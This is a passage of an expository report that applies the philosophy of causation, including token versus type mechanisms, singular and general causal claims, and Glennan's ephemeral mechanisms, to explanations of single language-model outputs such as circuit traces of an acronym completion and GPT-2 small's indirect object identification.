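# Token mechanisms and type mechanisms in explanations of single neural network outputs

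## Two questions about one output

Mechanistic interpretability research explains what a trained neural network does by describing the computation inside it. Researchers can trace, part by part, how a language model arrived at one output on one prompt. Such a trace explains a single event, but its readers usually also want to know how the model produces that kind of output in general. Philosophers of science have long distinguished the mechanism behind a particular event from the mechanism behind a recurring kind of event, and their distinction applies directly to these traces.

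In *Circuit Tracing* (2025), Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues gave a small language model the text "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", and the model continued it with "DAG". The name is fictional, so its acronym is unlikely to have appeared in the training text. One question is why the model wrote "DAG" here. An answer would identify the words in this prompt that mattered and the internal steps that led from them to the output, which Ameisen and colleagues drew as a graph. A second question is how the model completes acronyms in general. That answer would have to hold for names of two words and of six, names containing "of" and "the", and acronyms that appear thousands of times in the training text. The model may build the acronym of an unfamiliar name from its initials but retrieve a famous one, such as NASA, whole. If so, a complete and correct account of the "DAG" output would be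 wrong as an account of how the model completes acronyms in general.

The same two questions arise outside computing. In *Ephemeral Mechanisms and Historical Explanation*, the philosopher Stuart Glennan (2009) calls an explanation historical if it describes how a particular event came about, and ahistorical if it accounts for a repeatable phenomenon, such as the way stars generate energy. He applies both to the stock market crash of 2008. One can recount the decisions that led to it, including the decision not to bail out Lehman Brothers, or describe the crash as the end of a speculative bubble, a pattern that goes back at least to the trade in shares of the French Mississippi Company in the 1720s. Both explanations may be correct. Someone investigating who did what in September 2008 needs the first, while an economist worried about the next crash will learn more from the second.

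### Mechanisms and causal claims

Philosophers have defined "mechanism" in many ways since the 1990s, but most now accept the minimal definition given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science* (2015): a mechanism for a phenomenon consists of parts whose activities and interactions, organized in a certain way, are responsible for that phenomenon. The phenomenon being explained therefore determines which parts belong to the mechanism. An influential earlier definition by Machamer, Darden and Craver required "regular changes", but the minimal one drops this requirement to include mechanisms that work only once or irregularly. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) argues that interpretability researchers are looking for mechanisms in this sense, and that the search typically begins with a description of the phenomenon.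 That phenomenon can be one output on one prompt or a behaviour that shows up across thousands of prompts, and until a researcher says which, it is unclear what the proposed mechanism is meant to explain.

A token mechanism is the particular parts and interactions that produced one event on one occasion. For the crash of 2008, it includes certain officials, banks and traders, and what they did to one another that autumn. For the "DAG" output, it includes the parts of the network that were active on that prompt and their effects on one another and on the result. This mechanism occurs at a particular time and place and ends when the run ends.

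A type mechanism is a recurring organization of parts and interactions that produces a kind of behaviour on many occasions. Krickel, in *A Regularist Approach to Mechanistic Type-Level Explanation*, takes the release of neurotransmitters as an example. When an electrical signal reaches the end of a nerve fibre, calcium channels open and calcium flows in. Small sacs of neurotransmitter then fuse with the cell membrane and spill their contents into the gap between the cells. Neuroscientists offer this as an account of release in general, not of any single release. A type mechanism can recur without succeeding every time. Krickel discusses Jim Bogen's observation that the release mechanism fails more often than it works. How much regularity a type mechanism needs is disputed.

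A singular causal claim is a claim that one particular event caused another. Glennan's example in *Singular and General Causal Relations* (2011) is that the heat he applied to some butter in his kitchen one evening caused it to melt. "The word 'Digital' in this prompt caused the model to write a D" has the same form.

A general causal claim, such as "heating butter causes it to melt", is a claim that events of one kind cause events of another kind. Such claims can be true despite exceptions. Drowsy driving causes crashes, although most drowsy drivers get home. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Metaphysics of Causation* (2022) collects cases in which only one of a singular claim and its general counterpart is true. In one, a smoker reaches for a cigarette, knocks over an ink bottle and stains the carpet. The reaching causes the stain, but reaching for cigarettes does not in general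 cause stains. Conversely, drinking a quart of plutonium causes death, although nobody has ever died of it. Philosophers disagree about which sort of claim is more basic (Glennan argues for the singular), but the cases show that evidence for one sort is not automatically evidence for the other.

In this report, "token" is used in the philosophical sense of an individual instance of a type. Language modelling has an unrelated use of the word for a piece of text, which is always called a "text token" here.

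### What happens inside a language model

A language model reads and writes text tokens, each usually a word or part of a word. The model in the acronym example also has a special text token that works like a caps-lock key, so its continuation "DAG" is the single text token "dag" preceded by the caps-lock token. The event to be explained is therefore the choice of one text token.

For each text token in the prompt, the model keeps a vector, a long list of numbers that researchers call the residual stream at that position. The vector starts as a representation of the text token, combined in many models with its position in the sequence. It then passes through a stack of layers, each typically containing an attention block and an MLP block (for multilayer perceptron, a simple kind of neural network). Each block reads the stream, computes an output and adds it back to the stream. The residual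 stream is therefore a running sum, and a researcher can split the vector at any position into the contributions of the components that added to it. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a score, called a logit, for every text token in its vocabulary. The logits determine the probabilities of the possible next text tokens.

MLP blocks work on each position separately, so it falls to the attention blocks to carry information from one position to another. An attention block consists of several attention heads. For every position, a head computes a set of weights that say how much this position draws on itself and on each earlier one, and these weights make up the head's attention pattern. Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, write the calculation behind the pattern in a compact form.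 Leaving aside some details that vary between models, the score that a head gives to position s, when it is gathering information for position d, is

score(d, s) = x_dᵀ Ω x_s

where x_d and x_s are the residual stream vectors at the two positions and Ω is a matrix that belongs to the head. A further step turns the scores for position d into positive weights that add up to one.

The matrix Ω comes from training and stays the same for every prompt, while the vectors on either side of it come from the prompt. The network as a whole works the same way. Its weights, the numbers set by training, stay fixed while people use the model, but it computes new activations (its intermediate values) and attention patterns on each run. A trace of one output records the activations and attention patterns from a single run. If a type mechanism lies behind the output, something about it has to recur on other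 prompts, and the fixed weights are the obvious place to look. But the weights alone do not determine what happens on a given prompt, because a strong connection between two parts of the network has no effect when the sending part is inactive.

The most natural parts to study would be the individual neurons of the MLP blocks, but a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. Researchers therefore train a second, auxiliary model, a sparse coding model, which re-expresses the network's activations in terms of a much larger set of units, only a few of them active at a time. Such a unit is a feature. A feature is active on few inputs and often corresponds to a recognizable concept. On the acronym prompt, Ameisen and colleagues found three features active at "Digital", each of which responds to that word in different cases and contexts. (Interpretability papers also use "feature"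 for the thing out in the world that such a unit responds to, an ambiguity that Williams and colleagues criticize. Here it always means the internal unit.)

A circuit is a subgraph of the model's components and connections that someone proposes as the part that does a task or produces an output. The term can refer to either a type mechanism or a token mechanism. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) define a circuit as the subgraph responsible for some behaviour, and they look for one across a whole set of sentences. Franco and colleagues define a circuit for each prompt.

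Researchers test a proposed circuit by intervention, setting some internal quantity of the model to a chosen value and observing what follows. In the acronym case, Ameisen and colleagues reversed the sign of the activations in each word's group of features. Doing this for a word weakened the features that promote that word's initial. A group of features that promotes continuations starting with "DA" weakened when they suppressed "Digital" and also when they suppressed "Analytics", as one would expect if the group combines the two. These results are good grounds for singular causal claims about that run. For a general claim, one would want similar results on many other names, or some reason to think the results carry over.

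### The indirect object identification task

Much of the evidence about circuits comes from one small grammar task, indirect object identification (IOI). Wang and colleagues studied it in GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model with twelve layers of twelve attention heads each. A typical prompt is "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave the bottle to", and the correct next word is "Mary". John, the subject, appears twice, while Mary, the indirect object, appears once. A simple rule gives the answer: find the names, discard the one that occurs twice, and write the one that is left.

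Wang and colleagues generated their sentences from fifteen templates, filled with random names, places and objects. Across 100,000 such sentences, the model scored the indirect object above the subject 99.3% of the time. The indirect object's logit was higher by 3.56 on average, which corresponds to odds of about 35 to 1 in favour of the right name. The model gave that name an average probability of 49%, with the rest spread over all other tokens.

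*Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2026) defines a task in this kind of research as a distribution of prompts, a rule that fixes the correct answer to each, and a measure of success. The question of how GPT-2 small performs IOI is therefore about a population of sentences that somebody chose, while the question of why it wrote "Mary" after the sentence about the bottle is about one member of that population. Even a trivial change of wording alters the computation. If the first two names are swapped, so that the sentence begins "When John and Mary went to the store", "Mary" moves from the second word to the fourth. A head that copies the correct name to the output must then draw on a different position, using the same weights.

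### Why the difference matters in practice

Suppose a model has given one harmful answer and an auditor has to find out why. The auditor needs the token mechanism of that answer. An account of how the model normally handles such requests may not help much, because this time the model did something else. The same problem arises on a small scale in the IOI task, where a success rate of 99.3% leaves about 700 sentences in 100,000 on which the model did not prefer the right name. Zhang and colleagues point out that an explanation of how a model succeeds at a task need not explain why it fails. If a circuit outputs "Mary" on a sentence where the full model output "John", the circuit leaves out whatever tipped the model towards "John", which is what an auditor would need to find.

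For a developer deciding whether to release a model, by contrast, the inputs that matter most are the ones nobody has tried. A token mechanism alone gives no basis for predicting how the model will respond to them. In *Against Regular and Irregular Characterizations of Mechanisms*, DesAutels (2011) argues more generally that a notion of mechanism without any regularity cannot ground prediction or support strategies for intervening. He adds that requiring perfect regularity would exclude too many processes to be useful, and he settles on mechanisms that work with some probability. That is enough for the developer, provided that the probability is known and also holds for the new inputs.

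Many practical aims call for both kinds of answer. Wang and colleagues' reasons for studying mechanisms include predicting behaviour on unfamiliar inputs and identifying and fixing errors. Prediction needs a type mechanism, while identifying the source of a particular error needs a token mechanism. Fixing the error needs more than a token mechanism, because a repair changes the weights or the surrounding system and is meant to prevent the next error of the same kind, but tracing a single failure doesn't establish whether it belongs to a kind.

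## Whether single causes depend on general laws

Reaching for cigarettes does not generally stain carpets, but the smoker's accident with the ink might still be an instance of some other law, perhaps one about colliding bodies. Philosophers disagree about whether every true singular causal claim depends on such a law, and Glennan calls the two sides generalists and singularists. A generalist holds that the heat melted the butter in Glennan's example because the episode was an instance of a law about heat and butter. A singularist holds that the individual meltings are more basic, and that the general claim that heat melts butter is true because it describes them correctly.

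### Hume, Davidson and the singularists

According to Sosa and Tooley's *Causation* (1993), generalism has been by far the dominant view since the eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume. On Hume's account, when one billiard ball strikes another, the strike causes the second ball to move because the movement follows the strike and similar movements follow similar strikes. He argued that an observer of a single collision sees one event and then another, but never a connection between them. He thought an observer could recognise the sequence as causal, and predict the next one, only after seeing it repeated.

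In the 1960s, Donald Davidson kept the requirement that a law exist but dropped the requirement that anybody know it. *The Mishap at Reichenbach Fall* (Hitchcock 1995) describes his view as holding that if one event caused another, some law covers the two events under some description. That description may be very different from the one in the original claim. For example, the law that covers the melting butter might mention fat molecules but not butter.

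Curt Ducasse (in 1926) and Elizabeth Anscombe (in 1971) rejected Hume's starting point. Ducasse thought that Hume had wrongly looked for the connection as a third item alongside the cause and the effect, when it is a relation between them. Glennan compares this to seeing two people sitting side by side, which does not require seeing a separate "besideness". Ducasse held that we can likewise see that one change was the only one to occur immediately before another in its immediate surroundings. On his view, whether anything similar ever happens again matters to whether there is a law, but not to whether the first change caused the second. Anscombe thought that causation consists in an effect coming from its cause, as a child comes from its parents. Glennan illustrates her point with the myth in which the goddess Athena springs from Zeus's head after Hephaestus splits it with an axe. The story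 is intelligible even though axe blows do not generally produce children.

These arguments do more damage to Hume than to Davidson, who could agree that people recognise causes without knowing any law. Anscombe's complaint about Davidson was that he gave no reason to think that a law must be there. Woodward (1990), in *Supervenience and Singular Causal Statements*, supports this complaint with cases that involve chance. A seriously ill patient takes a drug that has some probability of causing recovery, but patients with this illness also sometimes recover spontaneously. Suppose that the drug causes recovery with probability 0.6 and that spontaneous recovery has an independent probability of 0.3. Treated patients then recover with probability

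0.6 + 0.3 − (0.6 × 0.3) = 0.72

The drug is a cause of 0.6/0.72, or five in six, of these recoveries and contributes nothing to the rest. Yet the same laws apply to all the patients who recover, and so do the same non-causal facts, since each was ill, took the drug and got better. Woodward concludes that laws and non-causal facts together do not determine which singular causal claims are true. A generalist can reply that a closer look at what happened in each body, and when, would separate the two groups. Woodward grants that it might, but asks what reason there is to believe that it always would. The case removes one motive for insisting on laws, the hope of explaining singular causation in terms of laws and non-causal facts alone, but it does not show that any recovery falls outside the laws altogether.

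### Producing an effect and making a difference to it

"Cause" can mean producing an effect or making a difference to whether it happens. This distinction is separate from the dispute about laws but easy to confuse with it. Glennan illustrates it with a firing squad. One soldier's bullet makes a wound that kills the prisoner, but the other soldiers' shots would each have been enough. The shot produced the death but made no difference to whether the prisoner died. In his second example, a driver fails to brake and runs into the car in front. Braking would have prevented the collision, so the failure to brake made a difference. But a failure to act is not an event and cannot produce anything, so it was the car's forward momentum that produced the collision.

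The distinction between production and difference-making (which Glennan also calls causal relevance) does not match the distinction between singularism and generalism. Production seems to suit singularism, since one can follow a particular bullet to a particular wound. Difference-making seems to suit generalism, because the usual way to find out whether something makes a difference is to compare many cases with and without it. But the claim about the driver is a counterfactual, a claim about what would have happened in other circumstances, and it concerns one driver on one occasion. Hall, in *Two Concepts of Causation*, likewise treats both production and what he calls dependence as relations between events. Counterfactuals about single occasions would count against singularism only if they were true because of general laws, and Glennan argues in his 2011 paper that they need not be.

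### The squirrel's kick

In an example from Elliott Sober, a golfer's putt is rolling straight towards the hole when a squirrel kicks the ball off its path. The ball bounces off an acorn and drops in. Kicks of that kind lower the chance of holing a putt, so in general they tend to prevent it. But this ball's path to the hole traces back to this kick, and Sober concludes that the kick caused the putt to go in. Sober (1984), in *Two Concepts of Cause*, therefore distinguishes property causation, in which a factor raises the probability of its effect against a given background, from token causation, which involves an actual physical connection between two events. Beebee (1998), in *Do causes raise the chances of effects?*, introduces the kick as a case on which philosophers' intuitions differ.

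Hitchcock thinks that such puzzles arise from leaving out what the cause is being compared with. In his main example, which he takes from I. J. Good, Moriarty is about to push a boulder off a cliff with a 90% chance of killing Sherlock Holmes below. Watson cannot see Holmes, but gets to the boulder first and pushes it in a random direction, which cuts the chance to 10%. The boulder kills Holmes anyway. Watson's push seems to have caused the death, although pushes of that sort prevent deaths. Written as probabilities, the two judgements are compatible:

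P(death | Watson pushes) > P(death | nobody pushes)

P(death | Watson pushes) < P(death | Moriarty pushes)

Both inequalities hold for this push and for pushes of this kind. According to Hitchcock, the apparent conflict comes from changing the alternative halfway through, and it gives no reason to think there are two sorts of causation.

This works better for Watson than for the squirrel. The obvious alternative to the kick is no kick, which would have made success more likely. Anyone who still calls the kick the cause of the holed putt is presumably relying on the ball's actual path. But a physical path is not enough on its own. Sober, in *Causal Factors, Inference and Explanation*, contrasts the kicked ball with a sprayed plant, where the probabilities have the same structure but the verdict is the opposite. In the version Hitchcock discusses, which comes from Nancy Cartwright, a gardener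 sprays poison oak with a defoliant that kills 90% of such plants, and hers survives. A continuous physical process, the plant itself, connects the spraying to the living plant a month later, but hardly anyone would say that the spraying caused it to survive.

Ellery Eells drew the most radical conclusion from cases of this kind. He held that singular and general causal claims are almost independent and that each needs its own theory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the idea of two distinct causal relations as prominent. For singular causes, Eells proposed tracking the probability of the effect over time. Suppose Watson's boulder can tip left, with a 98% chance of killing Holmes, or right, with a 2% chance. The push lowers the overall chance of death to 10%, but the boulder then tips left and the chance rises to 98%. On Eells's account, this rise just after the push makes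 the push a cause of the death. Hitchcock objects that if the boulder had tipped right and, improbably, still killed Holmes, Eells would have to say that the push did not cause the death, although people don't ordinarily distinguish the two cases in this way.

Eells is still right that neither a singular causal claim nor a general one can simply be inferred from the other, but the two may still be related. Hitchcock treats "David's smoking caused his lung cancer" and "smoking causes lung cancer" as comparing probabilities in the same way, the first for David and the second for anyone like him in the relevant respects. The general claim makes sense only if people who are alike in those respects have the same chances of lung cancer. If David and Mary matched on every relevant factor and their chances still differed wildly, there would be no general fact about smoking, but David's smoking could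 still have caused his cancer. On this account, singular causation can therefore exist without general causation, though Hitchcock does not try to define either in terms of the other.

### A cause that has never acted

Singularists have to explain what general claims are about. The simplest answer is that they sum up their instances, and Hitchcock's counterexample to it is the claim that eating one kilogram of uranium-235 causes death. Like the claim about plutonium, it has no instances, and human physiology and the physics of nuclear chain reactions make it true. It therefore cannot mean either of the following:

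for every person x, x's eating 1 kg of uranium-235 causes x to die

for some person x, x's eating 1 kg of uranium-235 causes x to die

Both are false, because a singular causal claim implies that the cause and the effect occurred, and nobody has eaten the uranium. Glennan accepts the point and rewrites the general claim as a counterfactual:

for every person x, if x were to eat 1 kg of uranium-235, x's eating it would cause x to die

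Its truth would then depend on the truth of singular counterfactuals, such as the one about what would happen to Emily if she ate it. This keeps the order of dependence that the singularist wants, provided that facts about Emily make the counterfactual about her true. A generalist will answer that the laws of physiology and physics make it true. Glennan needs to explain how one particular body, rather than the laws, can make it true.

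### Mechanisms as particular systems

Glennan holds that two events are causally connected when a mechanism links them, and that a mechanism is always a particular thing operating in a particular place over a particular period. For example, his own body is a mechanism that repeatedly reacts to coffee. Other people's bodies are built in broadly the same way, so a generalization about caffeine holds for many of them. In his view, it holds because each of these bodies works that way on particular occasions, or would if given coffee. This also explains why such generalizations are approximate and have exceptions, since no two bodies are exactly alike.

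The definition nevertheless contains a general element. The parts of a mechanism interact in ways that fit change-relating generalizations, which state how changing a property of one part changes a property of another and which continue to hold under intervention. Glennan includes them to deal with cases such as the chalk on a pool cue. A smear of chalk may pass from the cue to the cue ball and then to the eight ball through an unbroken series of physical contacts, but it has nothing to do with the eight ball's dropping into the pocket. Changing the smear would not change the path of any ball, whereas changing the speed of the cue would. An account of the shot needs generalizations of this sort to distinguish the factors that affected the outcome from those that did not.

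To connect these generalizations with particular mechanisms, Glennan uses the causal models that Judea Pearl and James Woodward developed. A causal model is a set of variables together with an equation for each variable that depends on others. Drawn as a graph, it has an arrow into each such variable from every variable in its equation. Glennan's example is a toilet. Pulling the handle pulls a chain, which opens a flapper valve at the bottom of the tank, and the water runs out. As the tank empties, the flapper valve closes and a float drops, which opens a second valve that lets water in. Once the flapper valve has closed and the float valve has opened, the tank fills, the float rises and the float valve shuts. The equation for the refilling has the form

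T₂ = f(V₁, B₂)

where T₂ stands for the filling of the tank, V₁ for the opening of the float valve and B₂ for the closing of the flapper valve.

To represent a mechanism, the equations must be modular, meaning that someone could in principle intervene on one variable (set it from outside) without disturbing the other equations. If someone lifts the chain in the tank by hand, the float should still respond to the water level as before. Woodward requires modularity because each equation should represent a distinct mechanism. Two mechanisms are distinct only if someone could interfere with either one without affecting the other.

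We can use a modular model to evaluate counterfactuals. To find out what would happen if the chain were broken, we cut the arrow from the chain to the flapper valve, leave everything else in place and work through the equations. The valve stays shut and the tank stays full. Glennan thinks the answer depends on how this toilet is built, so we don't need to survey other toilets. He admits that Pearl's formal definition makes a counterfactual true relative to a model, when we would like it to be true of the toilet itself. He also admits that counterfactuals depend on background conditions. If the flapper valve failed to close, water would keep running into the bowl, but only as long as the water supply stayed on.

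### The evidence of autopsies

Russo and Williamson (2010), in *Generic versus Single-case Causality*, test theories of causation against the way doctors establish causes of death. To show that a heart attack killed a man called Alf, a doctor needs evidence of a biological mechanism that links heart attacks to death, and evidence that the attack made a difference, for instance by bringing death on sooner. If causation were simply connection by a mechanism, they argue, evidence of the mechanism should be enough. Glennan replies that this evidence concerns heart attacks in general, and shows only that Alf's could have killed him. Suppose that Alf also had sepsis, which was causing several of his organs to fail, including his heart. The attack might then have made no difference to his death. The doctor has to establish a fact about Alf in particular, that he would have lived without the attack.

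The reply explains why a singularist should want both kinds of evidence, but not where the evidence comes from. Autopsies help answer that question. A pathologist who finds a deep stab wound in the aorta uses general knowledge of the circulation to infer that bleeding killed this person. Other studies begin with individual deaths. In one that Russo and Williamson describe, researchers went through 558 autopsies of patients who had died in hospital after a form of pneumonia, established the cause of death in each case, and only then asked which causes mattered across the group. A cause found in one case may not hold for the group, however. Russo and Williamson imagine a man whose unusual genes make a nightly glass of red wine fatal, even though the same habit protects the population he belongs to.

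They conclude that none of the usual accounts of how the two levels relate is well motivated. They propose to define causation through the practice of inference, so that causal relations are those an ideal reasoner with complete evidence would arrive at. Glennan answers that a variety of methods for finding causes does not show what makes causal claims true. This is a fair defence of singularism about truth, but it does not show that single causes can be known without general knowledge, and the pathologist plainly depends on a great deal of general knowledge.

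### Where mechanisms run out

Psillos (2004), in *A Glimpse of the Secret Connexion*, raises a different objection to Glennan's definition, which relies on counterfactuals. He argues that counterfactuals are more basic than mechanisms. Parts interact only if changing one would change another, so every mechanism needs counterfactuals, but a counterfactual may hold without a mechanism. For example, a perfectly randomized experiment could show that a treatment makes a difference to an outcome even if no mechanism connected the two and there were only a brute pattern of dependence.

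The objection is hardest to answer at the lowest level. The heart interacts with the blood through smaller parts, which have parts of their own, and unless this series is infinite, it must end somewhere. Glennan (2010), in *Mechanisms*, gives the example of two particles that attract each other in a world where Newton's physics holds. Each makes the other accelerate, and by hypothesis no further mechanism explains why. If all higher-level interactions depend on interactions like this one, and these depend on a law, then the generalist is right.

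Glennan first answers that the randomized experiment concerns evidence. Suppose someone flips a switch and a light comes on. Trying the switch at other times is a good way to test whether the flip caused the light to come on, but the results of those trials don't make it true that the flip caused it this time. He adds that Woodward's theory, which defines causes by the results of interventions, stops explaining causation at the same point. An intervention is itself a cause, and at the lowest level the theory is left with the unsupported claim that changing one thing would change another. Psillos proposes to support that claim with laws, understood as the generalizations in the simplest and most powerful description of everything that actually happens. Glennan objects that whether this switch turned on this light would then depend on events everywhere else. This objection will persuade only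 those who already think causation is local, which followers of Hume do not.

In the final section of the 2011 paper, Glennan sets out three accounts of a fundamental interaction. On a Humean account, the interaction is just an instance of a pattern, and laws summarise the pattern without making anything happen. On the second, real laws govern the interaction. On the third, which Glennan favours, one change produces another on that particular occasion, and any law describes the accumulated results of such interactions. The choice among these accounts determines whether causes at every level depend on general laws, because higher-level mechanisms can produce effects only if fundamental interactions do.

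Glennan rejects the Humean account because it conflicts with the belief that people change things by acting on them in the single case. Governing laws are harder to dismiss. Their defenders ask why satellites regularly follow elliptical orbits if no law makes them do so. Glennan answers that each body acts on the other at each moment, and that the regularity of the results does not show that they occur because of the regularity. He thinks a "higgledy-piggledy" world is possible, in which causes determine their effects but do so differently each time. That makes singularism coherent but does not explain why the actual world is regular. He also observes that the properties in many laws depend on particular structures. Butter, for example, has no single melting point because samples contain different mixtures of fats. He concedes that this does not extend to fundamental properties such as mass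 and charge. The Humean, governing-law and singularist accounts all fit everything that science has observed. He therefore concludes only that the mechanistic approach is consistent with singularism and fits it most naturally.

### What a singular claim can do without a law

If generalists are right, no singular causal claim is true without a law. On Hume's version, nobody can know such a claim without having observed a regularity. On Davidson's, someone can know that the heat melted this butter without knowing which law covers the event. The truth of the claim then implies that some law exists, but this helps little with prediction, because the law may describe the events in quite different terms. The law need not imply that the same heat will melt the next sample of butter, which may contain different fats. A full explanation would presumably have to state the law, since on this view the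 law connects the two events.

If singularists are right, a causal claim can be true of a sequence that happens once and falls under no law. Woodward describes how one might establish such a claim by showing that something was a possible cause of the event and then ruling out the other candidates. For example, when water freezes in a refrigeration unit, one can conclude that the unit caused it, because spontaneous freezing is physically possible but extremely unlikely. This method relies on general knowledge that the candidate is the kind of thing that can produce such effects in a range of circumstances, but not on a law that links cause to effect.

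On Glennan's version of singularism, explanation also needs something general, because only change-relating generalizations distinguish the speed of the cue from the smear of chalk. But these generalizations describe how the parts affect one another, and none has to cover the whole sequence. To explain how the squirrel's kick led to a holed putt, one needs to know how a rolling ball responds to a kick and how it rebounds from an acorn, but one doesn't need a law about squirrels and putts. Glennan calls the episode an ephemeral mechanism, a short-lived arrangement of parts that interact in reliable ways.

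## Glennan's ephemeral mechanisms

Glennan proposed the idea of an ephemeral mechanism because existing theories of mechanisms left out most of what historians explain. The philosophers who revived the subject around 2000 took their examples from things that work in much the same way each time, such as synapses and clocks. But a historian who explains the fall of the Roman Empire is explaining a single event, produced by a combination of circumstances that nobody expects to recur. Glennan thinks people still use the word "mechanism" correctly when they ask what mechanism brought the empire down.

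### Salmon's network of causes

In the 1980s, the philosopher Wesley Salmon had already developed a theory of explanation that dealt with single events. He argued that we explain an event by locating it in the causal nexus, his term for the network of causal processes that cross and affect one another. For Salmon, a process is something that persists through space and time and can carry a mark, meaning a change in one of its properties. A rolling ball and a ball at rest are both processes. Two processes interact when they meet and change each other. To explain how an eight ball ended up in the corner pocket, Salmon would trace the interactions from the cue to the cue ball, then to the eight ball, and then to the pocket.

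Glennan finds two faults in Salmon's theory. Hitchcock illustrated the first with the example of a chalked cue. The cue gives the cue ball both momentum and a smear of chalk. Both are marks, and nothing in Salmon's theory determines which of them mattered. Hitchcock argues that relevance holds between properties, whereas Salmon's explanations include only processes and their intersections.

The other fault concerns grain, the level of detail at which one describes an event. Suppose the KGB captures a spy because a mole in the CIA passed on information. It makes no difference whether the mole wrote the information down, spoke it or handed over a flash drive, so a good explanation mentions the information and leaves out the medium. The causal nexus contains both, and Salmon offered no rule for choosing between them. He moved further from an answer in 1994, when he redefined an interaction as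 an exchange of a conserved physical quantity, such as momentum. A phone call to the KGB may well involve such exchanges, but they do not explain the capture.

Historians' narratives raise the same two problems. Carl Hempel argued in 1942 that a narrative explains only if a general law covers each of its steps. Defenders of narrative replied that a historian can first recognize that one event produced another, and look for generalizations afterwards. Glennan thinks these defenders must then explain how the historian separates the relevant events from the rest, and justify the way narratives change scale. Accounts of the Confederate defeat at Gettysburg, for instance, move freely between a commander's state of mind and the movements of whole divisions.

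### The three conditions

Glennan's solution keeps the mechanists' account of how parts interact and drops their assumption that the parts form a stable system. An ephemeral mechanism, as he defines it, is a collection of interacting parts that meets three conditions:

1. Direct, invariant, change-relating generalizations characterize the interactions between the parts.
2. The parts may have come into their configuration by chance or through outside factors.
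3. The configuration is short-lived and unstable, and does not belong to a multiply realized type.

An interaction is direct if one part acts on another with no third part in between, and a generalization is invariant if it continues to hold when someone intervenes. By a multiply realized type Glennan seems to mean simply a kind of configuration that occurs many times. (Krickel uses "multiple realization" in the more usual sense, for a single phenomenon that different mechanisms can produce.)

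Glennan's example of an ephemeral mechanism is the one that led to the death of the literary critic Roland Barthes in 1980. Barthes was on his way home from a lunch with François Mitterrand when a laundry truck hit him as he crossed a Paris street. The parts of this mechanism include Barthes, Mitterrand, the other guests, the truck, and the stoplights and sidewalks along the route.

The collision is an instance of a generalization about people and large vehicles, which relates changes in the vehicle to changes in the injury. We can use it to identify which properties of the truck mattered. Its solidity and momentum did, but the name of the laundry on its side did not, since repainting the truck would have left the injuries as they were. We can also use the generalization to decide how finely to divide the accident into parts. The right part to name as colliding with Barthes is the truck rather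 than its bumper, because the bumper moves with the truck it is attached to, and a loose bumper would not have had the momentum to do such damage.

Barthes and the truck met by chance, which Glennan's definition allows but does not require. If rival critics had hired the driver and the waiters to arrange the accident, Glennan would still call the mechanism ephemeral, because the arrangement was so fragile that Barthes would have lived if the timing had been slightly different. The arrangement was also not of a kind that recurs. Barthes did not regularly have lunch with Mitterrand, and laundry trucks, unlike guillotines, do not regularly kill people.

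Generalizations therefore apply to the individual links between events. Someone who knows how vehicles injure people can understand the last step of the story, although no generalization connects lunches with Mitterrand to fatal accidents. Unlike Hempel's laws, the generalizations Glennan has in mind have exceptions and depend on further mechanisms. A regiment typically marches when a general orders it to, but only because the army has a chain of command, which a garbled message or a mutiny can break.

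The battle of Antietam, an American Civil War example in Glennan's (2014) *Aspects of Human Historiographic Explanation*, shows the same pattern on a larger scale. On 17 September 1862, about 75,000 Union soldiers fought 55,000 Confederates to a stalemate, because poor coordination among the Union commanders kept them from using their full strength. The casualties in each part of the field depended on the size, position and orientation of the opposing forces, as they presumably would in other battles, but that arrangement of troops existed for only one day. The example also suggests why changes of scale are legitimate. A commander's hesitation changes the orders, and the orders change what a division does, so a narrative that moves from the commander to the division follows the dependencies between them.

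Glennan considers how reliable the links must be by imagining a graduate student who loses his mother in an accident, is left by his girlfriend, fails his exams and then kills himself. We may grant that these events led to the suicide, but most students in that position would not kill themselves. Glennan concludes that a narrative fails to explain an outcome to the extent that it fails to show that the outcome was necessary.

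This seems too strict. Krickel quotes Salmon's view on paresis, a late complication of syphilis. Untreated latent syphilis only sometimes leads to paresis, but it causes every case, so it explains why a particular patient has paresis. Glennan could accept this without giving up his definition. The generalizations solved the problem of the chalk because they relate changes in one part to changes in another, and a generalization can do that even when the effect is unlikely.

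### One event, two explanations

The two explanations of the 2008 crash, as a series of decisions and as the end of a bubble, correspond to two kinds of mechanism. The decisions of the Treasury, the Federal Reserve and others formed an ephemeral mechanism. A market is a system whose parts include buyers, sellers, products and money. Generalizations describe how buyers respond to price changes, and together the parts produce bubbles under certain conditions. Glennan mentions the dot-com bubble of the late 1990s as another product of this system. An account of how markets produce bubbles is still a narrative, since it tells how earlier events lead to later ones, but it is a generalized one. Someone who recognizes the 2008 crash as an instance of this narrative has understood something about the crash.

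Historians of the First World War often say both that the assassination of Archduke Franz Ferdinand caused the war and that Europe's alliances, its arms race and its system for mobilizing reserves had made war essentially inevitable. Glennan thinks both claims can be right, because they explain the event under different descriptions. An explanation of why the war began when and where it did has to mention the assassination and the accidents that surrounded it. But a stable system of governments and armies may be enough to explain why the great powers of Europe went to war at all.

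The philosopher Kim Sterelny similarly distinguishes actual-sequence explanations from robust-process explanations. The outcomes of robust processes do not depend on what particular individuals decide. *Historicity and explanation* (Ereshefsky and Turner, 2019) reports one of his examples, a cycle of chronic instability that is supposed to affect all empires.

People can disagree about how ephemeral an event was even when they explain the same outcome at the same level of detail. Many historians argue that the Allies were more or less certain to win the Second World War once the United States joined, because its enemies could not reach its factories. Others think the Allies came close to losing. They can point to the battle of Midway, whose outcome depended on the American carriers having been away on manoeuvres during the attack on Pearl Harbor, and on the luck and skill of a couple of pilots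 who landed the crucial bombs. The two sides disagree about whether the Allies would still have won if details like these had been different.

The biologist Stephen Jay Gould raised the same issue about Cambrian animals. He argued that the lineages that survived were no fitter than those that died out, so a second run of history could have produced very different animals. His opponents thought natural selection kept the possible outcomes within narrow limits.

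Ephemerality is a matter of degree, and depends on how much the circumstances could vary without changing the outcome. Settling the dispute about Midway would require reasons to believe that the battle would or would not have ended the same way under different circumstances. A complete record of what happened would not provide them, just as a complete trace of one output would not show how a language model responds to a slightly different prompt.

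### Whether mechanisms have to be regular

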